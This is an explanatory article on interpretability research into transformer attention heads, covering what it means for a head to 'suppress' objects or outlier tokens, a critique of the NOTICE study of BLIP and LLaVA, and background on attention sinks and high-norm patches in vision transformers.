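# Attention heads that suppress outliers or objects in transformers: evidence, functions and how to test them

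## What it means for an attention head to suppress something

A transformer is the type of neural network behind nearly all current language models and most models that answer questions about pictures. Its attention heads carry information from one place in the input to another. A model has many heads (the base version of BERT, an early language model, has 144), and researchers often study what individual ones do. They report that a head may hold down a word the model is about to repeat, an object in an image, or a token that draws far more attention than its content would explain. This role is usually called suppression.

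Researchers use "suppress" to mean different things. *What Do VLMs NOTICE?* (Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues, 2024) reports "object suppression" and "outlier suppression" in BLIP and LLaVA, two models that take both images and text, and assigns these labels by where a head's attention falls. In work on language models, the term more often means that a head's output lowers the score of some word. A third use is based on what happens when an experimenter removes the head. These are separate properties, and the arithmetic of a single head shows how a head can have one without the others.

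### From tokens to word scores

A transformer receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and an image as patches, which are small squares cut from the picture in a grid. It turns each token or patch into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. Each position in the sequence then has one running vector, called the residual stream, which the layers change only by adding to it. In each layer, a set of attention heads adds its outputs, and then a feed-forward block adds its own. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) points out that whatever one component adds therefore stays in the stream unless a later component deletes it, which it can do by adding the negative.

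Feed-forward blocks work on each position separately. Attention is the only operation that moves information between positions. *Sightline* (2026), a paper about tracing data through language model applications, bases its theory on this fact.

In most current models, the layer first rescales the vectors to a standard size (layer normalisation). A head then updates position $i$ as follows.

1. It multiplies the vector $x_i$ by a learned matrix $W_Q$, which gives a query, and the vector $x_j$ at every position it can read by a matrix $W_K$, which gives a key.
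2. It takes the dot product of the query with each key and divides by the square root of their length $d$. The result is a score for each source position, $s_{ij} = (x_i W_Q)\cdot(x_j W_K)/\sqrt{d}$.
3. It passes the scores through the softmax function, $a_{ij} = e^{s_{ij}}/\sum_k e^{s_{ik}}$. These are the attention weights. None is negative, and they sum to 1.
4. It multiplies each source vector by a third matrix, $W_V$, which gives a value, and averages the values using the attention weights.
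5. It multiplies the average by an output matrix $W_O$ and adds the result to the residual stream at position $i$.

Steps 4 and 5 are linear, so one can write the whole output as a sum over source positions:

$$\text{output}_i = \sum_j a_{ij}\,(x_j W_V W_O)$$

Each term is an attention weight $a_{ij}$ times a vector we can call the projected value of that position. Researchers say that a head "looks at" or "attends to" a token when $a_{ij}$ is large, and that it "writes" the vector it adds.

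The two factors come from different matrices. Elhage and colleagues stress that which positions a head reads from is separable from what it reads there and how it writes it. In their thought experiment, the model runs once to record all the attention weights, then runs again with those weights frozen. In the simplified models they study, which have no feed-forward blocks, the word scores in the second run are a linear function of the input tokens. The architecture doesn't tie the two factors together, though training may well do so in a given head.

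*Attention is Not Only a Weight* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2020) shows that a head can give a token a large attention weight and still move almost no information from it. Earlier work had found that BERT's heads put remarkably large weights on the separator, a token that marks the end of a passage. Kobayashi and colleagues ran 992 Wikipedia passages through BERT, measured the length of the weighted, projected vectors instead, and found that the separator contributed little. Its larger weights tended to be offset by shorter projected vectors before weighting, with a rank correlation of −0.69, against −0.06 for ordinary tokens. Vector length measures the size of a contribution but not its direction, which a claim about suppression also needs.

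For that one has to go on to the model's output. After the last layer the model multiplies the final vector by an unembedding matrix, which has one column $u_w$ for each word $w$ in the vocabulary. The result is the word's logit, its raw score before the model converts scores to probabilities. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, lay out what follows from the additive design: the logit is itself a sum, with one term for every head and feed-forward block. One can split a head's term further, by source position. If the model is predicting from position $n$, source $j$ contributes through this head

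$$a_{nj}\,(x_j W_V W_O)\cdot u_w$$

to the logit of $w$. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) uses the same kind of dot product to measure how much a head writes in the direction of a given token. The product can be negative. Since attention weights cannot be, the sign always comes from the projected value.

### Two ways of giving an image to a text model

BLIP and LLaVA apply this formula to different sets of positions, which affects what a low attention weight on an object can mean.

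*BLIP* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2022) keeps image and text in separate sequences. A vision transformer encodes the image as a sequence of patch vectors, plus one vector for the whole image. Each block of the text encoder has a cross-attention layer between self-attention over the text and the feed-forward layer. Its queries come from the text, and its keys and values come from the image. Each head's weights form a table of patches against words, which *Visual Analytics for Efficient Image Exploration and User-Guided Image Captioning* (2023) analyzes. Each word's weights sum to 1 over the image alone, so if a head reduces the weight on a dog in the picture, the weight on other image vectors must increase.

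LLaVA has no such separate channel. In *Visual Instruction Tuning*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) take patch features from CLIP, an existing image encoder, and multiply them by a learned matrix to give them the same form as word embeddings. The language model then processes the image features and words in one sequence with its ordinary self-attention. LLaVA-1.5, the version that Golovanevsky and colleagues studied, replaces the single matrix with a small two-layer network, as *Comparison Visual Instruction Tuning* (2024) describes. Its image encoder divides a 336-by-336-pixel image into 576 patches of 14 by 14 pixels. Here a head's weights sum to 1 over image and text together, so weight that moves off the dog's patches may go to the question or a punctuation mark, and the head may draw hardly anything from the image.

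Both layouts remain standard options. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) names cross-attention and "prefix-style conditioning" as the routes by which an image reaches a text decoder. Golovanevsky and colleagues also took the two models' attention maps from different positions in the text, using the correct answer word for BLIP and the marker that opens the assistant's reply for LLaVA.

### Three claims that share a word

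Let X be the object, word or outlier token that a head supposedly suppresses. An outlier token is a token or patch that has unusually large activations or receives unusually high attention.

One claim is that the head *attends away from* X, meaning that it gives X less attention weight than some baseline. This claim has no clear meaning unless the baseline is specified. A weight of 0.02 on one patch is low if the average head gives that patch 0.20, but it is more than ten times the weight each patch would get from an even spread over 576 patches, which is about 0.0017. Golovanevsky and colleagues compare each head with the average of all heads, and both of their suppression labels are claims of this type.

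Suppression can also mean that the head *writes against* X, adding a vector that lowers the logit of the corresponding word. This depends on the projected value as well as the attention weight. Elhage and colleagues saw hints of something related in heads that attend mainly to the current token and have an output-value matrix with large negative eigenvalues, so that along some directions they write back the reverse of what they read. They suggested that this might be a mechanism for clearing information out of the residual stream. The best-documented case in language models is copy suppression, in which a head attends to an earlier word and lowers that same word's score.

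The remaining claim is that *removing the head makes the model favour X more*. This is a claim about the whole network, because removing the head can change what every later component does. The result also depends on how the head is removed. Ferrando and colleagues list the usual options, which are to replace the head's output with zero, with its average over other inputs, or with its value on one other input. Suppose a head lowers the score for "dog" by 2.4 on a picture of a dog and by 2.0 on average across other pictures. Other things equal, setting its output to zero raises the score by 2.4, while replacing the output with the average raises it by 0.4. The 2.4 includes the head's general bias against the word, whereas the 0.4 reflects only its response to this particular picture.

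"Favour" is also a relative term. Ferrando and colleagues note that adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. A fall in the logit of "dog" is therefore informative only relative to the logits of other words, so many experiments report a logit difference, the logit of the correct answer minus that of a chosen wrong one.

Researchers also use "suppress" for something they do to a head, which is to switch it off or scale it down. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) reviews such work and describes it as "successfully suppressing toxic outputs" through intervention on selected heads. If switching a head off makes toxic text less likely, the intact head was, if anything, promoting that text, which is the opposite of suppressing it. A sentence such as "suppression of head 7 reduced mentions of the object" is easy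 to misread, because it describes a head that had promoted those mentions.

### An invented example: the word "dog"

The following numbers are made up. Suppose a model is about to answer a question about a picture of a dog and, for simplicity, only one patch contains the dog. In an ordinary head, the projected value of that patch adds 3 to the logit of "dog" at full attention weight, and all other patches add 0. The last column shows the effect of setting the head's output to zero if nothing else in the model reacts.

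| Invented head | Weight on the dog patch | Effect of the patch at full weight | Contribution to "dog" | Change in "dog" on removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attends to the dog as the average head does | 0.20 | +3 | +0.60 | −0.60 |
| Attends away from the dog | 0.02 | +3 | +0.06 | −0.06 |
| Attends to the dog and writes against it | 0.80 | −3 | −2.40 | +2.40 |
| Attends away, with a negative value | 0.02 | −3 | −0.06 | +0.06 |

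The head that attends away from the dog still adds 0.06 to the "dog" score. It lowers that score only relative to an imagined copy of itself that kept its attention weight at 0.20, which would add 0.54 more. If the other query-key scores stay the same, the dog's query-key score must drop by about 2.5 to bring the weight from 0.20 down to 0.02. A further drop would bring the head's contribution closer to zero but not below it, because softmax weights can't be negative. Removing the head would lower the "dog" score by 0.06. A head can therefore attend away from an object without subtracting from its score, and removing the head doesn't necessarily raise that score.

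The head in the third row suppresses "dog" in the sense most people would expect. Its −2.40 divides the odds of "dog" against any other word by about 11, if nothing else changes. It has to attend to the dog to do this. The last row has the same negative projected value but an attention weight of only 0.02, so the effect shrinks to −0.06, which would be hard to detect. On an attention map, the third head would look like a dog detector. Someone searching the maps for suppressing heads would pick the head in the second row, which raises the score, and miss the one in the third.

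Removing a head can also make the model favour a token more, even if the head didn't write against that token. For example, another invented head adds 1 to the logit of "cat" and nothing to the logit of "dog". Removing it leaves the logit of "dog" unchanged but shifts the gap between the two by 1 in favour of "dog".

### Where the example is too simple

The assumption that other patches add 0 is the weakest. The image encoder is itself a transformer, and attention in its many layers can spread information about the dog to other patches before the text model receives the output. The weight that leaves the dog patch goes to other positions, whose projected values also affect the head's total. Suppose a head puts 0.02 on the dog and 0.90 on an outlier patch in the background. If the outlier's projected value adds −1 to "dog" at full weight, the head's total is +0.06 − 0.90, or −0.84, so the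 head writes against the dog through a patch that shows no dog. If the outlier's value is +1, the total is +0.96 and the head supports the dog. The attention map is identical in both cases. BLIP is close to this example, because the head that Golovanevsky and colleagues label as suppressing objects attends strongly to outlier patches, so its effect on the answer depends on what those patches contribute.

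The table also counts only the direct path from the head to the word scores. Later heads and feed-forward blocks take the head's output as input, and they may pass it on, reverse it or leave it unused. When the head is removed, they may also change their own outputs in ways that restore part of the lost effect, which researchers call self-repair. Ferrando and colleagues list self-repair among the reasons why it is hard to infer a component's role from interventions. If later components lower the score of "dog" by a further 2.40 when the head is removed, the final score stays the same, even though the head had been lowering it directly. In BLIP, the cross-attention heads in question are in the text encoder and a separate decoder produces the answer, so these heads can affect an answer word only through other components.

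Normalisation is the last complication, because it means the contributions are not strictly independent of one another. Before each block, and usually once more before the unembedding, the model divides the vector by a measure of its overall spread, which depends on everything in the vector. Ferrando and colleagues note that one can treat normalisation as a fixed linear step if the spread is assumed to be constant. The sums above rely on that assumption, but ablation can change the spread. If removing a head with a large output reduces the spread by a tenth, every remaining contribution grows by about 11 per cent, including contributions to "dog" from parts of the model that the experimenter didn't change.

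## The BLIP and LLaVA study: activation patching and attention maps

Golovanevsky and colleagues first posted their paper on the NOTICE experiments in June 2024 and published it at NAACL, a computational linguistics conference, in April 2025. They used activation patching to find heads that affect a model's answers, then assigned each head a role based on its attention maps. The patching is causal evidence that a head affects the answers, but the label "suppression" is based on the maps.

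### Questions with two possible answers

Golovanevsky and colleagues tested BLIP-VQA-Base, a version of BLIP for answering questions, and LLaVA-1.5-7B. Each test item is a picture with a question that offers two answers, such as whether a person is feeling happy or angry. They built the items from three existing image collections:

- SVO-Probes has more than 48,000 pairs of images and descriptions, and labels each picture with a subject, a verb and an object, such as "puppy, lying, grass".
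- MIT-States has over 53,000 images of 245 kinds of object in various states, for example modern and ancient buildings.
- FER-2013 has 35,887 greyscale pictures of faces, 48 pixels square, sorted into seven emotions.

SVO-Probes includes wrong answers. For MIT-States, the researchers chose a wrong state from the same category as the right one (colour, shape or texture) and used word embeddings to avoid pairing near-synonyms such as "huge" and "large". For the faces, they chose a wrong emotion from an opposing group.

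This task was not easy for the models. An answer counted as correct only if it matched exactly, including capitalization and verb endings.

| Image collection | BLIP accuracy | LLaVA accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| SVO-Probes | 16.1% | 40.9% |
| MIT-States | 44.6% | 67.8% |
| Facial expressions | 66.1% | 79.3% |

BLIP's score of 16.1 per cent is far below the 50 per cent expected from picking one of the two options at random. The strict marking probably explains part of the gap, but the paper doesn't break down the errors.

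The patching experiments used 500 items per task that BLIP had answered correctly. In half of them the correct option came before the word "or", and in the other half after it. The paper gives no separate selection rule for LLaVA. Starting from correct answers makes sense because the method needs a right answer to restore, but the sample can miss strong suppression. If a head suppresses the right word so strongly that BLIP gets the item wrong, that item is excluded. On SVO-Probes, the sample represents only the sixth of items that BLIP answers correctly.

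### Patching a puppy into a picture of a goat

Activation patching means copying an internal value from one run of a model into another and measuring the effect on the output. The paper's example uses two photographs from SVO-Probes, one of a puppy and one of a goat, both lying on grass. The model gets the same question for both, with "puppy" and "goat" as the answer choices. The experiment has three runs.

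1. In the clean run, the model gets the puppy picture, and the experimenter records its internal values.
2. In the corrupt run, the model gets the goat picture with the same question, which should move its answer towards "goat".
3. In the patched run, the model gets the goat picture again, but at one chosen place the experimenter overwrites the current value with the one from the clean run. The model then computes all later steps as usual.

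The chosen place might be the output of one attention head at the word "puppy" in the question. If pasting in that output moves the answer back towards "puppy", it carries information that helps the model tell the two pictures apart.

Golovanevsky and colleagues measure the movement in two ways. One is the change in the probability of the correct answer, which they call restoration probability. The other, which they use for individual heads, is based on the logit difference:

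$$D = \text{logit}(\text{puppy}) - \text{logit}(\text{goat}), \qquad \text{effect} = D_{\text{patched}} - D_{\text{corrupt}}$$

Suppose, using invented numbers, that $D$ is +4 in the clean run and −3 in the corrupt run. If patching one head raises $D$ from −3 to −2.6, the effect is +0.4, which closes about 6 per cent of the gap of 7. A negative effect would mean that the head's clean output pushes the answer further towards "goat".

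The effect includes everything that later layers do with the pasted value, so it can't separate what the head writes about the word from how other components use it. It also compares what the head does with a puppy picture to what it does with a goat picture, so it doesn't show what would happen if the head were absent. The study has no ablation experiment and doesn't analyze the direction in which the heads write.

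The researchers also ran the experiment with the picture held fixed and the text changed. They used symmetric token replacement, swapping both answer options for two wrong options from another item with the same number of tokens. They never corrupted the picture and the text together.

### Why the researchers rejected random noise

An earlier study, *Towards Vision-Language Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), applied this kind of patching to BLIP. It corrupted the image with Gaussian noise, adding random numbers to the vectors that represent the picture until the model no longer answered correctly. The study concluded that representations in later layers mattered for all tokens.

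Golovanevsky and colleagues object that noisy vectors are unlike anything the model normally processes, so its behaviour on them may not tell us much about how it ordinarily works. They cite Fred Zhang and Neel Nanda, who found that noise can give "illusory" patching results and recommended token replacement for text. There was no equivalent for pictures, so Golovanevsky and colleagues introduced semantic image pairs, in which two pictures differ in one labelled property, as the puppy and goat photographs do.

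When the researchers patched whole feed-forward blocks, noise highlighted only the last layer, while image pairs also highlighted early and middle layers. They also made artificial pairs by using Stable Diffusion, an image generator, to repaint one part of a photograph, for example turning the sand under a seated man into a chair. These pairs gave results similar to those from the real pairs, although the generator sometimes introduced faults such as extra fingers.

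This comparison shows that the choice of corruption changes the result, but not which result is right, because nobody knows in advance which layers of BLIP matter for the task. The researchers rely on other studies, mostly of language models, that found middle layers important. The general argument against noise is stronger than this comparison, because the model can process a real photograph of a goat normally.

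Two real photographs with matching labels can still have different backgrounds. Golovanevsky and colleagues acknowledge this, but they cite work in which vision transformers identified objects regardless of background, and conclude that only the labelled content needs controlling. That assumption may be good enough for finding heads that recognise a puppy, but it is less safe for heads that attend to outlier patches, which the study describes as uninformative parts of the picture. If those patches fall in different places in the two photographs, or hold different content, patching a head that attends to them transfers that difference too. The repainted pictures would have kept much more of the background constant, but the researchers report results from them only for whole blocks, not for single heads.

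### How they chose the heads

They next patched individual cross-attention heads in BLIP and self-attention heads in LLaVA. In BLIP they patched at the correct answer word in the question. Patching at that position in LLaVA had little effect, with the largest average effect of any head only 0.016. They therefore moved to the marker that opens the assistant's reply, where some heads had average effects as high as 0.4. An effect of 0.4 multiplies the odds of the right answer against the wrong one by about 1.5, and an effect of 0.016 by about 1.02.

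Part of that contrast is unsurprising, because the marker is at the end of the prompt, where LLaVA produces its answer, so a head there can write directly into the vector that determines the answer. A head at an earlier word can affect the answer only if later layers use what it wrote. Golovanevsky and colleagues infer from the 0.016 that self-attention plays no pivotal role in tying the answer word to the relevant patches. That figure is also consistent with many heads each contributing a little to the link.

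For BLIP, the study reports effects of up to 20 per cent under image corruption and 6 per cent under text corruption. Its formula gives a difference in logits, and the paper doesn't explain what the percentages are relative to.

The study calls a head "universal" if its effect is consistently two standard deviations above the average, whatever the task and whichever input is corrupted. Taken literally, this rule admits only one BLIP head, L3.H0 (layer 3, head 0, counting from zero). It excludes both BLIP heads that the study describes as suppressive, because L5.H3 passes only when the image is corrupted and L0.H11 only when the text is. The study seems to have applied a looser rule, under which a head must pass on all three tasks for at least one kind of corruption. Its results table accordingly sorts the heads into vision heads, text heads and multimodal heads, which pass for both kinds.

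If effects followed a bell curve, about 2.3 per cent of heads would exceed the threshold on any one task by chance, or about three of BLIP's 144 cross-attention heads and 23 of the 1,024 heads in LLaVA's language model. Some heads will therefore nearly always pass on a single task, however small the effects are. It is much harder to explain by chance why a head passes on all three tasks, and this consistency is the best evidence in the study. It supports the claim that these heads affect the answer, but it doesn't show what they do.

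Golovanevsky and colleagues also make a claim about attention based on patching alone. They write that self-attention in layers 16 to 25 of LLaVA "attends away from the correct answer token" when the picture changes. But the plot they cite measures restored probability, not how much attention the token received. A low or negative value means that patching self-attention at that token failed to restore the answer's probability or lowered it further.

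### How they assigned the roles

To assign roles to the selected heads, the researchers mapped attention weights from the patched positions to the image and compared each head with the average head.

In both models, a few patches dominated the average attention map. Golovanevsky and colleagues call these patches outliers and define them by their extremely high average attention scores, but give no numerical cut-off.

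| BLIP head | Passes the threshold when they change | Attention on objects and states | Attention on faces | Role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L3.H0 | the picture or the text | towards the object | towards the mouth | object detection |
| L5.H3 | the picture only | away from the object, strongly towards outliers | away from outliers | object suppression; on faces, outlier suppression |
| L0.H11 | the text only | away from outliers, evenly over the rest | the same | outlier suppression |

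The paper has no numerical test for these roles. It doesn't define how far below average attention must fall to count as suppression, or report how many of the 500 items showed the pattern for a given head. It gives only example images and averages. The maps also show attention only from the correct answer word. If L5.H3 attends weakly to whatever is in the foreground, regardless of the word, its map for "puppy" would look the same, and "object suppression" would be a misleading name for the head's role.

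For L3.H0, the attention maps and patching results agree fairly well. The head attends to the object that the word names, and it matters both when the picture changes and when the word changes, as one would expect of a head that matches words to regions. The roles of the other two heads fit their patching results less well.

Golovanevsky and colleagues caution, citing Sarah Wiegreffe and Yuval Pinter, that attention gives a plausible but "not necessarily faithful" rationale for a model's prediction. They add that their heads "consistently, and causally, influence model logits". That is true, but they patched each head's output, which depends on both the attention weights and the values the head reads from each image patch. The experiment therefore can't show that the low attention weight on the puppy, visible in the map, produced the effect.

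### Does L5.H3 work against the object?

The selection rule gives a reason to doubt the "object suppression" label for L5.H3. It picks heads whose effects lie two standard deviations above the average. These effects are positive unless the average is far below zero, which would be odd when restoring clean values. If the effect of L5.H3 is positive, pasting its output from the puppy run into the goat run moves BLIP's answer towards "puppy", which would mean the head helps the model name the object.

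A head that suppresses objects would have a negative patching effect. If a head lowers the score of whatever animal is in the picture by 0.4, then in the goat run it lowers "goat", which adds 0.4 to the gap in favour of "puppy". When its output is replaced with the one from the puppy run, it lowers "puppy" instead, which subtracts 0.4 from the gap. The patching effect is therefore −0.8. This would put the head at the bottom of the ranking, and a rule that selects only the top heads would discard it.

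The argument's one weak point is that the paper's text doesn't give a signed value for L5.H3. If the researchers ranked heads by the absolute size of their effects, which they don't mention doing, L5.H3's effect could be negative, making it a real candidate for a head that suppresses the object. The sign of its average effect would distinguish between the two readings.

If L5.H3's effect is positive, the head may take a little useful information from the puppy's patches despite its low weight on them. It could also suppress an absent object by making "goat" less likely when the picture shows a puppy. Or the help could come from the outlier patches, to which the head attends strongly. Golovanevsky and colleagues describe those patches as non-informative, yet in the same passage they liken them to outliers in language models that store information about the task. If outlier patches hold information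 about the whole picture, L5.H3 may be getting it from them.

The text-corruption results also hint that L5.H3's usefulness depends more on the picture than on the word. If the head avoids the region named by a word, its behaviour should change when the word changes. It should attend away from the puppy when the question is about the puppy, but it has no particular region to avoid when the question is about something that isn't in the picture. Its output at that position should then differ between the two questions, and if the difference mattered to the answer, the head should pass the threshold under text corruption. It doesn't pass consistently. This is only weak evidence, because a head can fail the threshold and still have an effect.

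L5.H3 gives outlier patches a lot of attention on SVO-Probes and MIT-States but little on facial expressions. Golovanevsky and colleagues call these two functions closely related, although they are opposites with respect to outliers. They describe the head as "interpretably polysemantic", meaning that it performs different understandable functions on different inputs. The head may well have two functions, or it may have a single behaviour that looks different on different material. A face probably fills most of a 48-pixel picture, which leaves little background to attend to, and the word in question names an emotion instead of a thing. The researchers didn't test whether the kind of image or the kind of question causes the switch.

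### L0.H11 and the claim of robustness

Golovanevsky and colleagues write that L0.H11 has "a crucial role in filtering out irrelevant visual information" and that this makes the model more robust, but they didn't measure robustness. One way to do so would be to add irrelevant material to the pictures and compare BLIP's accuracy with the head intact and disabled.

The patching results don't support the claim either, because L0.H11 has no significant effect when the picture changes. The head could still filter visual information by removing the same useless material from both the puppy and goat pictures. Patching would miss this because it detects only differences between the two runs.

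The head does respond to the text, which is hard to reconcile with its role. In the text experiment, the picture stays the same. BLIP's image encoder doesn't take the question as input, so the image vectors and the values L0.H11 computes from them are identical in the clean and corrupt runs. Only the attention weights can differ. If the head ignored outliers and spread its attention evenly over all other patches, whatever the word, its output would be the same average in both runs. Patching it would then change nothing, and it could not have passed the threshold.

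So the head's attention must vary with the word to some extent. The variation may be slight, since corrupting the text has small effects, and it may not be visible on a coloured map. If so, the head affects the answer through departures from the even spread of attention, while the role describes only the even spread itself.

Golovanevsky and colleagues add that the head "significantly reduces the mean of the average cross-attention outputs", but give no figures. If "outputs" means attention weights, this can't be right over the whole image, because every head's weights sum to 1 and so their mean is always 1 divided by the number of image vectors. If it means the vectors the head writes, the claim makes sense but needs numbers.

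### LLaVA: one role for every head

Golovanevsky and colleagues assign all the universal multimodal heads in LLaVA the same role, outlier suppression. Because none of these heads attends to the relevant object, they conclude that cross-attention ties words to image regions and LLaVA's self-attention doesn't. This comparison between BLIP and LLaVA is doubtful because the positions in the text differ.

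The study gives every selected head the same role, but it includes no maps of unselected heads to show whether they differ. Many of them could qualify for the same role, because the baseline is an average, which a few extreme heads can raise. Suppose that in a layer with 32 heads, 5 put 0.5 of their attention on an outlier patch and the other 27 put 0.01 on it. The average is then about 0.087, and by the study's standard all 27 heads far below it would be suppressing the outlier.

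A LLaVA head can also look like an outlier suppressor because it attends mostly to the question and gives every image patch a low weight. The researchers don't report each head's total attention to the image.

The conclusion about image regions has another gap because the researchers describe maps only for LLaVA's multimodal heads, whereas in BLIP they gave roles to vision and text heads as well. The results table for LLaVA also lists twelve vision heads, which pass the threshold only when the picture changes. If any LLaVA heads connect the answer to a region of the image, these are the natural place to look. The abstract nevertheless states that the important self-attention heads in LLaVA "only perform outlier suppression".

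It is also unclear which heads these are, because the published paper contains conflicting lists and a version of the preprint by Golovanevsky and colleagues has a different one.

| Place | Number of multimodal LLaVA heads | Heads |
|---|---|---|
| Main text, published version | 7 | L16.H24, L18.H10, L18.H30, L19.H15, L21.H30, L28.H2, L31.H27 |
| Results table, published version | 8 entries, 7 different | as above, but L28.H7 in place of L28.H2, and L16.H24 twice |
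| Appendix, published version | 6 | none named |
| Results table, a preprint version | 6 | L15.H5, L16.H5, L16.H24, L17.H22, L18.H30, L19.H15 |

The confusion of L28.H2 and L28.H7 looks like a typing error, and the repeated L16.H24 may be there in place of an eighth head. The appendix's count of six is probably left over from the preprint table. The difference between the preprint and the published version is more serious, because only three heads appear in both lists. The published version lists two of the preprint's multimodal heads, L15.H5 and L17.H22, as vision heads and omits L16.H5. The preprint table also has no vision head for BLIP, so it doesn't include L5.H3, the object suppression head. Golovanevsky and colleagues don't explain the changes. Without the underlying values, one can't tell whether they corrected a mistake, changed the threshold or patched at a different position, and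 each would have different implications for how stable the selection is.

The published version also leaves a blank in the appendix, where the sentence on how many of LLaVA's important heads lie in layers 14 to 18 still reads "x / y". A count from the published table gives 13 of 21. Those 13 are mostly vision heads, which have no role. Four of the seven heads that the study calls outlier suppressors lie in later layers.

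## What outlier tokens are and what attending to them does

Golovanevsky and colleagues assign roles to heads in BLIP and LLaVA largely based on how much each head attends to outlier patches. The effect of this attention on the answer depends on what the head picks up from those patches. Other researchers have studied this in image encoders, LLaVA and language models.

### Three ways for a token to stand out

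A token's vector can be unusually long, which is called having a high norm. One or two numbers in the vector can be far larger than the rest, and these are called massive activations. A token is called an attention sink if it receives a large share of attention even though its content is of little use for the task.

Papers differ in how they identify outlier tokens and in the cut-offs they use. *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (Darcet, Oquab and colleagues, 2023) described outlier patches in image encoders and identified them by the length of their vectors. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (Jiang, Dravid and colleagues, 2025) uses the same criterion to search for the neurons that produce such patches. *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models* (Neo, Ong and colleagues, 2024) applies it to the image tokens that enter LLaVA's language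 model, and *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (2026) uses it to compare encoders. *See What You Are Told* (Kang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) instead looks for massive activations inside LLaVA's language model.

| Study | Where it looks | What counts as an outlier |
|---|---|---|
| Darcet and colleagues | Output of DINOv2, an image encoder | Length above 150 (2.37% of tokens) |
| Jiang and colleagues | Two image encoders | Length above 75 in OpenCLIP, above 150 in DINOv2 |
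| *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* | Several image encoders | The longest 2% in each model |
| Neo and colleagues | Image tokens entering LLaVA's language model | Length more than two standard deviations from the mean (3.1 tokens per image on average) |
| Kang and colleagues | Inside LLaVA's language model | A massive activation at least 20 times the vector's typical entry |
| Golovanevsky and colleagues | Attention maps of BLIP and LLaVA | Extremely high average attention, no cut-off |

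Token vector lengths in DINOv2 fall into two separate groups, so the cutoff of 150 isn't arbitrary. A percentile cutoff would label 2 per cent of tokens as outliers even without a gap between groups. It would do so in the original DINO, an earlier encoder in which Darcet and colleagues found no outliers.

Kang and colleagues compute, for a vector $x$ with $D$ entries,

$$\phi(x) = \max_{d \in \text{sink dimensions}} \frac{|x_d|}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{D}\sum_k x_k^2}}$$

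and count a token as a sink if $\phi(x) \geq 20$. In LLaVA-1.5-7B the sink dimensions are numbers 1415 and 2533 out of 4,096. They are the same two as in Llama 2, the text model from which LLaVA's language model descends. At the cut-off, one entry accounts for about a tenth of the vector's squared length.

The three properties often go together, but not always. Jiang and colleagues followed 1,000 images through OpenCLIP and found that the vectors for certain patches became very long after the feed-forward block of layer 6, and that these patches began receiving high attention immediately afterwards. In LLaVA, Kang and colleagues found that high-attention image tokens were irrelevant to the word being processed if they had massive activations and relevant if they didn't. Some other tokens had massive activations but received little attention.

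A criterion based on attention alone, such as that of Golovanevsky and colleagues, can therefore select patches that a model attends to because they are useful. Averaging over many pictures reduces this risk but may not remove it, since photographers tend to put the subject in the middle. Darcet, Jiang, Kang and their colleagues did not test BLIP, so their results don't show whether its most attended patches have large norms or massive activations.

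### How softmax can produce a sink

The usual explanation for sinks starts from the rule that a head's attention weights sum to 1.

1. A head can't attend to nothing. Even if no position holds anything useful to it, it must distribute a full unit of attention.
2. If all the projected values have ordinary lengths, their weighted average will usually have a noticeable length as well, and the head adds it to the residual stream whether it helps or not.
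3. If one position has a projected value near zero, the head can avoid this by attending there. With 0.95 of the weight on that position, the other positions together contribute at most a twentieth of an ordinary value.
4. Softmax never gives a weight of exactly zero, so the head needs a large gap between scores. To put 0.95 on one of 576 patches when the other 575 tie, the gap must be $\ln(0.95 \times 575 / 0.05)$, or about 9.3.
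5. A massive activation can supply the gap, because many heads can learn keys that respond to it. After normalisation it also crowds out the rest of the vector, so the position's key and value become nearly the same for every input.

In *Quantizable Transformers*, a paper about compressing models, Bondarenko, Nagel and Blankevoort (2023) traced extreme activations in BERT and vision transformers to heads that learn to leave the residual stream almost unchanged. In BERT, these heads attend to tokens like the separator, whose small contribution Kobayashi and colleagues had already measured. Softmax can approach zero but never reach it, so training keeps pushing the attention scores further apart. The outliers shrank when Bondarenko and colleagues let the softmax reach exact zeros or gave each head a gate that could close. This is good evidence because both experiments changed the supposed cause.

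Later work has mostly kept this explanation and added to it. Jiang and colleagues cite Mingjie Sun and colleagues (2024), who found that massive activations act as constant biases. In that case, a sink's value needn't be zero, but the head adds nearly the same vector every time. Schallon (2026) reviews other recent results in *Surgical Repair of Collapsed Attention Heads in ALiBi Transformers*. Gu and colleagues report that over 70 per cent of heads treat the first token as a sink. Agarwal and colleagues (2025) add a learnable term that relaxes the rule that attention weights must sum to one, which makes sinks unnecessary. Ruscio and colleagues (2025) instead connect sinks to a fixed reference point for the model's representations, and the form of that point depends on how the model encodes position.

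The requirement that attention weights sum to one constrains BLIP more than LLaVA. A cross-attention head in BLIP must put its weight on image vectors even when it has nothing useful to add, whereas a head in LLaVA can put it on the start-of-text token.

### What the long patches in image encoders hold

Darcet and colleagues found high-norm patch tokens in DINOv2, OpenCLIP and DeiT-III, three encoder families trained with different methods. In the largest DINOv2 model, these tokens emerge around layer 15 of 40, and only after the first third of training. They tend to lie in plain areas where a patch closely resembles its neighbours, so overwriting them loses little information.

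Darcet and colleagues trained linear classifiers on single tokens to see what information the patches contain. The classifiers identified an ordinary patch's position in the image 41.7 per cent of the time, against 22.8 per cent for an outlier. Outliers were more useful for classifying the whole image. On a collection of car photographs, classifiers named the right class 85.2 per cent of the time from one outlier, against 10.8 per cent from one ordinary patch. The difference was much smaller on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday images, at 69.0 against 65.8 per cent. They conclude that large models reuse redundant patches to store and process global information. The classifiers show that the outliers contain this information, but later heads may not use it.

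They then added four blank tokens, called registers, to the input and retrained the models. The long patches disappeared. DINOv2's ImageNet accuracy rose from 84.3 to 84.8 per cent, and its score for labelling every pixel of a scene rose from 46.6 to 47.9. A program that finds objects from the encoder's features without labels gained more with DINOv2, locating 55.4 per cent of objects on one test set instead of 35.3. With OpenCLIP it did slightly worse (37.1 instead of 38.8).

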